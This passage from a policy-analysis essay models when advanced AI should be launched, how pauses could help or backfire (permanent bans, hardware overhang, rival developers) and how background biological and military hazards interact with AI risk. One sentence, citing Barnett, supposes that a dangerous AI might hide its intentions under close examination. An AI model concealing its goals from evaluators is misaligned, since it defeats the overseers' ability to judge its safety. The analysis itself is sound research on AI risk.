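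In Binder's terms, the roulette case has γ = 0, meaning the launch risk never falls. Waiting then adds background risk and gains nothing, unless the planner is willing never to launch. The ζ = 2 case gives another reason to delay that Binder's formula leaves out, because taking longer over each stage of development can help even if researchers learn nothing while a finished system sits unused.

Allowing for policy strengthens the case for acceleration. Once society is giving up some consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(curvature − 1). With the values Trammell and Aschenbrenner use as an illustration, β = 2 and a curvature of 1.5, that limit is 5. Acceleration can lower risk in this way because one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. A wastewater monitoring system that detects new pandemics early protects people equally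 well whether one laboratory or ten are working on pathogens. Safety equipment inside each laboratory doesn't work this way, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the effect.

Testing and correcting a particular AI system seems more like laboratory equipment than wastewater monitoring, since each new system needs its own tests. Their model also leaves out safety knowledge that builds up during a wait. So their transition-risk case doesn't support or count against delaying AI. It shows that the answer depends on how the risk responds to time and speed, which nobody has measured for AI.

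### AI before or after dangerous biotechnology

The background hazard could also jump suddenly instead of rising gradually, as McAleese feared might happen with synthetic biology. Suppose that in ten years a new method lets many more people make a dangerous pathogen, and the hazard jumps from 0.1% to 1% a year. In the standard example, another year of research would by then remove much less risk than a year at the new hazard would add. The best date for AI is therefore just before the new method arrives, and the total risk is about 4.6%.

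If the hazard jumps only to 0.3%, the best date is a little over two years after the new method arrives, because until then safety work still removes more risk than the extra biological danger adds. The order of arrival matters most when the other technology is very dangerous, its date is predictable and safety work has already slowed. Nobody can predict the date of such a method to within a year, so a planner would have to spread the jump over a range of dates, which makes it more like the gradual rise in the earlier table.

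These results assume that delaying AI does not slow biotechnology. If AI does much of the work of biology, a delay would slow biology too. In the case where the hazard doubles every ten years, a delay that halves the pace of dangerous biology would make the hazard double every 20 years, and the best delay would lengthen from 14 years to 17. If the delay stopped the rise, the best delay would be 23 years. If every year's delay of AI postponed the new pathogen method by a year, the jump in hazard would never come before the launch, and the best delay would again be 23 years instead of ten.

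Slower AI would also slow the development of vaccines, detectors and the other defences on Shulman's list. Whether the hazard rises faster or slower during a delay then depends on whether pathogen engineering or defensive research relies more on AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging methods for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing all research. If governments can do that, they can lower the background hazard without changing the date of advanced AI.

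### Dangers from AI that is already in use

Existing AI systems might also raise the background hazard before anyone launches an advanced one. The most direct test so far is a randomised trial, reported by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, of whether language models help novices with practical laboratory work. It found no significant effect. This is better evidence than a model's score on a written biology test, which doesn't measure skill at handling cells and equipment. The trial could have missed a modest effect, but it is a reason to doubt that the models it used, from mid-2025, had already made novices much more dangerous. It gives much less information about newer models or about trained biologists, who need different help.

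Computer attacks and military uses of AI matter here only if they could cause permanent harm. Growiec and Prettner note that armies already use AI to identify targets and steer drones, and that the pressure to hand decisions to AI may be strongest in war. An AI that can break into computer systems could do serious harm, and might even help someone gain access to weapons. But Thorstad points out that even the deliberate misuse of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Cyberattacks could therefore become much more frequent and damaging while adding little to λ, unless they make a great-power war or an engineered pandemic more likely.

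If existing AI doubled the background hazard to 0.2% a year, the best delay in the standard example would fall from 23 years to about 16, assuming a successful launch would end the extra danger. But if the danger comes from making capable systems widely available, the launch could increase it, and evidence of the higher hazard would then be a reason to lower φ and wait longer.

A pause on releasing more capable models would also stop this part of the hazard from growing, but a pause on only the largest new systems might not, if existing ones become cheaper and spread more widely. Greenblatt's proposed two-year pause leaves existing systems in use, so it would need some protection against misuse during the pause. Even so, two years at a doubled hazard add only about 0.4 percentage points of risk, far less than he estimates the pause would remove.

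## What if the delay itself does harm?

The formulas so far assume that delay lowers launch risk, increases exposure to background risk and changes nothing else. Near the end of his paper, Bostrom warns that nobody has that kind of control over delay, and he lists fourteen ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm. He doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. They can still be included in the break-even condition, since each one mainly affects λ, p or γ.

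| Effect on the model | Failures on Bostrom's list |
|---|---|
| Adds to the yearly hazard (λ) | The pause never ends; the apparatus that enforces it turns totalitarian; a recession breeds pessimism and conflict; the world spends longer exposed to existing AI and other dangers |
| Raises the launch risk (p) | Work moves to less scrupulous developers; a national-security exemption moves it into the military; the race between states sharpens; states cheat on a treaty or fight over accusations of cheating; hardware and algorithms pile up |
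| Slows safety progress (γ) | Rules produce paperwork and no safety; an early pause looks pointless and uses up the will for a later one; warnings go unheeded, nothing happens, and the people who gave them lose credibility; activists turn to extremism and opinion polarises; AI companies close ranks against safety researchers |

The simple model already counts the longer exposure to other dangers, but not the other harms of delay. A few of these can happen even without a pause, because a failed campaign for one can still discredit its supporters or intensify an AI race. Bostrom adds that a failed campaign might also do good, for example by winning more money for safety work as a milder alternative.

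### A pause that never ends

Suppose that in each year of a pause there is a chance κ (kappa) that the pause becomes permanent, and that this forfeits nearly all of humanity's future. For a planner who counts only the long-run future, a permanent pause is then as bad as a fatal pandemic, so κ simply adds to λ:

p* = (λ + κ) / (λ + κ + γ)

The table applies this to the standard example. "Total risk" now includes the chance of a permanent pause.

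| Yearly chance of permanence (κ) | Launch threshold | Best delay | Total risk at the best date | Total risk after 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 23 years | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 16 years | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| 0.5% | 5.7% | 6 years | 8.8% | 13.8% |
| 1% | 9.9% | about 1 month | just under 10% | 23.1% |

At 0.5% a year, the best delay is barely better than launching immediately. A planner who ignored κ and waited the full 23 years would do considerably worse than one who launched immediately.

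In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), the accelerationist Matthew Barnett argued that this danger should be taken seriously. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose open-ended legal limits that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. That estimate can't be used as κ, because it includes bans that eventually end. In the standard example, a ban that ends is safer for humanity than an immediate launch unless it lasts more than about a century. On the person-affecting view, however, a fifty-year overrun is a disaster, since most people now alive would die before it ended.

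Some past moratoriums ended, while others led to lasting restrictions. Scientists lifted the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research also ended. But the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning and on editing inherited genes are still in place. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy was meant to last three months but became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. Barnett chose these cases to show that both outcomes happen, so they don't show how often each one does. The oldest of the bans has lasted only 63 years, well short of permanent.

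He expects a pause on AI to be extended by default. If companies had to prove that a system was safe, he doubts they could do it within decades, because a dangerous system might hide its intentions even under close examination. People who fear for their jobs could also push to extend a pause that safety advocates had meant to be short.

Barnett's own figures are part of the case against a high κ. He estimated that training a human-level AI might eventually take only about 10^24 operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years, so hardware progress alone would cancel an elevenfold price rise within about a decade. An estimate from computer vision suggests that better algorithms also halve the computation needed every nine months. If that held generally, the two together would cancel the price rise in about two years, which would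 make a permanent ban hard to sustain.

Barnett concluded that only a world government with intrusive surveillance could maintain a delay for more than a few decades. Such a government might be an existential catastrophe if it became a permanent tyranny, so that risk would count toward λ. He cites East Germany, where decades of communist rule still affect how people vote, as evidence that political culture outlasts the regime that formed it.

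Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a review of a 2023 debate whose participants all thought AI dangerous, calls it "silly to worry about world dictatorships here". Treaties usually fail because states don't sign them or don't keep them, and voters would turn against a ban once it affected their laptops. David Manheim, who argued for a pause in the debate, pointed out that most treaties do some good and none has yet produced global tyranny. But the review concedes that people a century ago would have thought it impossible for California to nearly ban building houses without a police state.

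A κ of 0.5% a year means about a 5% chance that a ten-year pause never ends. That seems conceivable for a strict worldwide ban but much too high for a pause by one company.

### What a world without advanced AI is worth

The table also assumes that a permanent pause is worth nothing. If it would leave humanity with a share s of the value of a successful launch, each year of delay is worthwhile as long as

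γp > λ(1 − p) + κ(1 − p − s)

The last term is the chance of getting stuck multiplied by what humanity would lose if that happened. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, humanity has a 65% chance of long-run survival on its current path. If we use 0.65 as a rough value for s and set κ at 0.5%, the threshold falls from 5.7% to 2.6% and the best delay rises from 6 years to about 13. If s is larger than 1 − p, the term is negative, and getting stuck is better than launching.

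Others are more pessimistic about a world without AI. Astral Codex Ten gives a chance of over 50% that within a century without AI, people will be dead or in steep social and economic decline, and about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world. The review still favours short, carefully designed pauses. Even if the whole 50% chance of death or decline counted as existential catastrophe, which is too harsh, the background hazard would be about 0.7% a year. If launch risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, the best delay would still be 11 years.

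### Hardware and algorithms that pile up

A pause that lasts too long risks becoming permanent, and a pause can also do harm when it ends. If chips keep improving during a ban on training larger models, developers could train much more powerful systems as soon as the ban lifts. Progress would then come in one jump instead of gradually, with time to find faults in weaker systems. People call this stored potential an "overhang".

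Suppose the build-up raises the launch risk by a proportion β (beta) each year while research lowers it by γ. The risk then falls at a net rate of γ − β. If γ is 10% and β is 8%, the net rate is 2%, and the lowest achievable total risk is 8.2% instead of 3.3%. With γ still at 10%, the planner should launch at once if β is above about 9%. If β is above 10%, each year of waiting makes the launch more dangerous and adds background risk.

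Pausing might instead add a fixed amount of risk however long the pause lasts, for example because the restart is disorderly. If it adds two percentage points to the launch risk, a pause shorter than about two and a half years does more harm than good, but the best delay is still 23 years. A fixed penalty therefore counts most against short pauses, unlike a build-up that keeps growing, which counts against long ones.

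The size of the build-up probably depends on what the pause covers. At the rates Barnett quotes, five years of hardware progress would make computing three to six times cheaper, while five years of algorithmic progress at the computer-vision rate would cut the computation needed about a hundredfold. A ban on large training runs that leaves small experiments alone might therefore let far more algorithmic progress build up than hardware progress. Neither figure is a forecast, because algorithmic progress would presumably slow somewhat without large models to test ideas on, and companies could stockpile chips.

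There is little historical evidence that such jumps happen. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for other cases and answered its title question "No", though it allows two partial exceptions. Land speed records showed something like an overhang, but only briefly, and few people worked on them. The US navy may have grown in a similar way between the world wars, but no other great power's navy did, and a navy's tonnage depends more on international politics than on technology. This evidence lowers the odds of a large jump in AI, though perhaps not by much, because AI progress follows unusually directly from adding computing power, and the supply of computing power would keep growing during a pause.

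AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a rapid catch-up requires somebody to suddenly reverse or evade the restriction, and progress to be able to return to roughly where it would have been without the restriction. Governments could avoid the first condition by raising the limit in steps. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, expected this to be difficult because countries outside the agreement would be catching up and there would be political pressure to lift all restrictions at once.

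McAleese worries less about the jump than about cheap hardware letting more organisations build a superintelligence, including small ones that couldn't afford a safety team and would be hard for inspectors to find. With more competitors, agreement would be harder to reach. If anyone could eventually build one on a personal computer, the danger would recur every year, as part of λ, instead of coming from a single launch. He suggests slowing hardware progress too, which would keep the number of capable developers small without taking time from alignment research, although he admits that chip makers have strong reasons to resist.

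### Rivals who don't wait

Binder's planner decides when the only launch happens. A real developer that waits may find that somebody else has launched. Suppose a rival launches first with a yearly chance ρ (rho), and its launch would fail with probability q. Waiting another year is then worthwhile for humanity only if

γp > λ(1 − p) + ρ(q − p)

The expected loss from being overtaken is the chance of it happening multiplied by how much more dangerous the rival's launch would be. In the standard example, another year of waiting initially gains about 0.9 points if nobody else can launch. If the rival's launch has a 20% risk, that gain disappears once the rival has about a 9% chance a year of launching first. At 30% a year, the expected loss is about three points.

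This is the strongest argument for a careful developer to launch early, but it depends on the strong assumption that a successful launch stops the rival from launching a dangerous system afterwards. If it doesn't, launching first adds the risk from the developer's own system to the risk from the rival's.

When the rival is equally careful, q equals p and the extra term vanishes at first. Unilateral delay then does humanity no harm, but it may do no good. Suppose two developers are equally advanced, and each could launch today at a 10% risk or in a year at 9%. If both wait, humanity gains about 0.9 percentage points. If one waits and the other launches, the risk is still 10% and the one that waited has lost the market. A developer that cares at all about winning therefore has a reason to launch, whatever the other does. So does a state that expects its rival to use AI against it, even apart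 from any fear for its own survival.

Belrose listed several ways in which a pause by some countries could raise both ρ and q. The least safety-conscious researchers in those countries might work remotely for laboratories elsewhere. Governments outside the pause might spend heavily on AI to get ahead, and illegal laboratories might rent computers abroad. She also expected safety research to need official approval, which would lower γ in the countries that paused. Supporters of a pause reply that governments can monitor the powerful chips that training requires and refuse to export them to countries that don't join. That would lower ρ for some years, until those countries made good enough chips of their own.

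In the debate, Gerald Monroe took the number of countries that built nuclear weapons as a sign that a pause on AI was impossible. Manheim answered that treaties had limited both arsenals and proliferation, and that bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning had worked. He later said Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium was harder than he had argued from the nuclear analogy. Barnett's comparison with tax havens also suggests that a moratorium would be hard. Governments have repeatedly tried and failed to close them, and he thinks the reward for defecting on AI would be far greater.

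A pause might also leave worse people in charge of the launch. Greenblatt guesses that the chance of such a shock is 1% a year. If it doubled a launch risk of 10%, each year of delay would add 0.1 percentage points of risk, about as much as the background hazard. War would do more damage, which McAleese attributes to its effect on cooperation. Even a war that came nowhere near ending civilisation could wreck agreements between laboratories and push states into reckless competition.

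### One company, one government or a treaty

How much each of these terms matters depends on who pauses. Bostrom compares three cases.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause is short, needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, so κ is close to zero. Astral Codex Ten calls a pause timed this way "surgical". If the leader is on the verge of dangerous AI and its rival is two years behind, the leader should wait just under two years. In the standard example, that lowers total risk from 10% to about 8.4%. But it may be unclear how long the lead is or when the dangerous stage begins, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. Three months of steady safety progress at 10% a year lowers a 10% launch risk by only 0.25 percentage points. If Bostrom is right that safety progress comes in a burst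 once the system exists, the reduction would be about 2.6 points. The company pauses of 2026 were closest to this kind, though they covered particular training runs and not a finished superintelligence.

A national moratorium could last longer, and Bostrom sees more ways for it to go wrong, including militarisation and a leader using AI to seize power. He thinks a moratorium that officials adopt for practical reasons is less likely to become permanent than one that a popular movement wins by making superintelligence itself taboo. A government could instead allow any system that meets a safety standard. That might be better in theory, but Bostrom doubts that officials could write the criteria precisely enough. Manheim proposed something similar, a regulator that would clear small systems quickly and examine the most powerful ones, with a pause only until the regulator was ready to start work.

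An international prohibition with effective verification and no military exemptions could bring ρ close to zero. But κ would then be at its highest, because development could not continue anywhere. With weak enforcement, the ban would be less likely to be permanent, and more of the work would happen in secret programmes or in the states least willing to cooperate.

Bostrom also describes a more limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were level as they approached dangerous systems, neither could risk pausing alone, but both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest computing centres were idle. Suppose both sides already had the finished system and the agreement lasted six months. On Bostrom's schedule of safety progress, a 10% launch risk would fall to about 6.6%, and added background risk would offset less than 0.05 percentage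 points of that gain. The pause would be a mistake only if its disruption added more than three points to the launch risk. If safety progress instead reduced launch risk at a steady 10% a year, with no burst, less than half a point would be enough.
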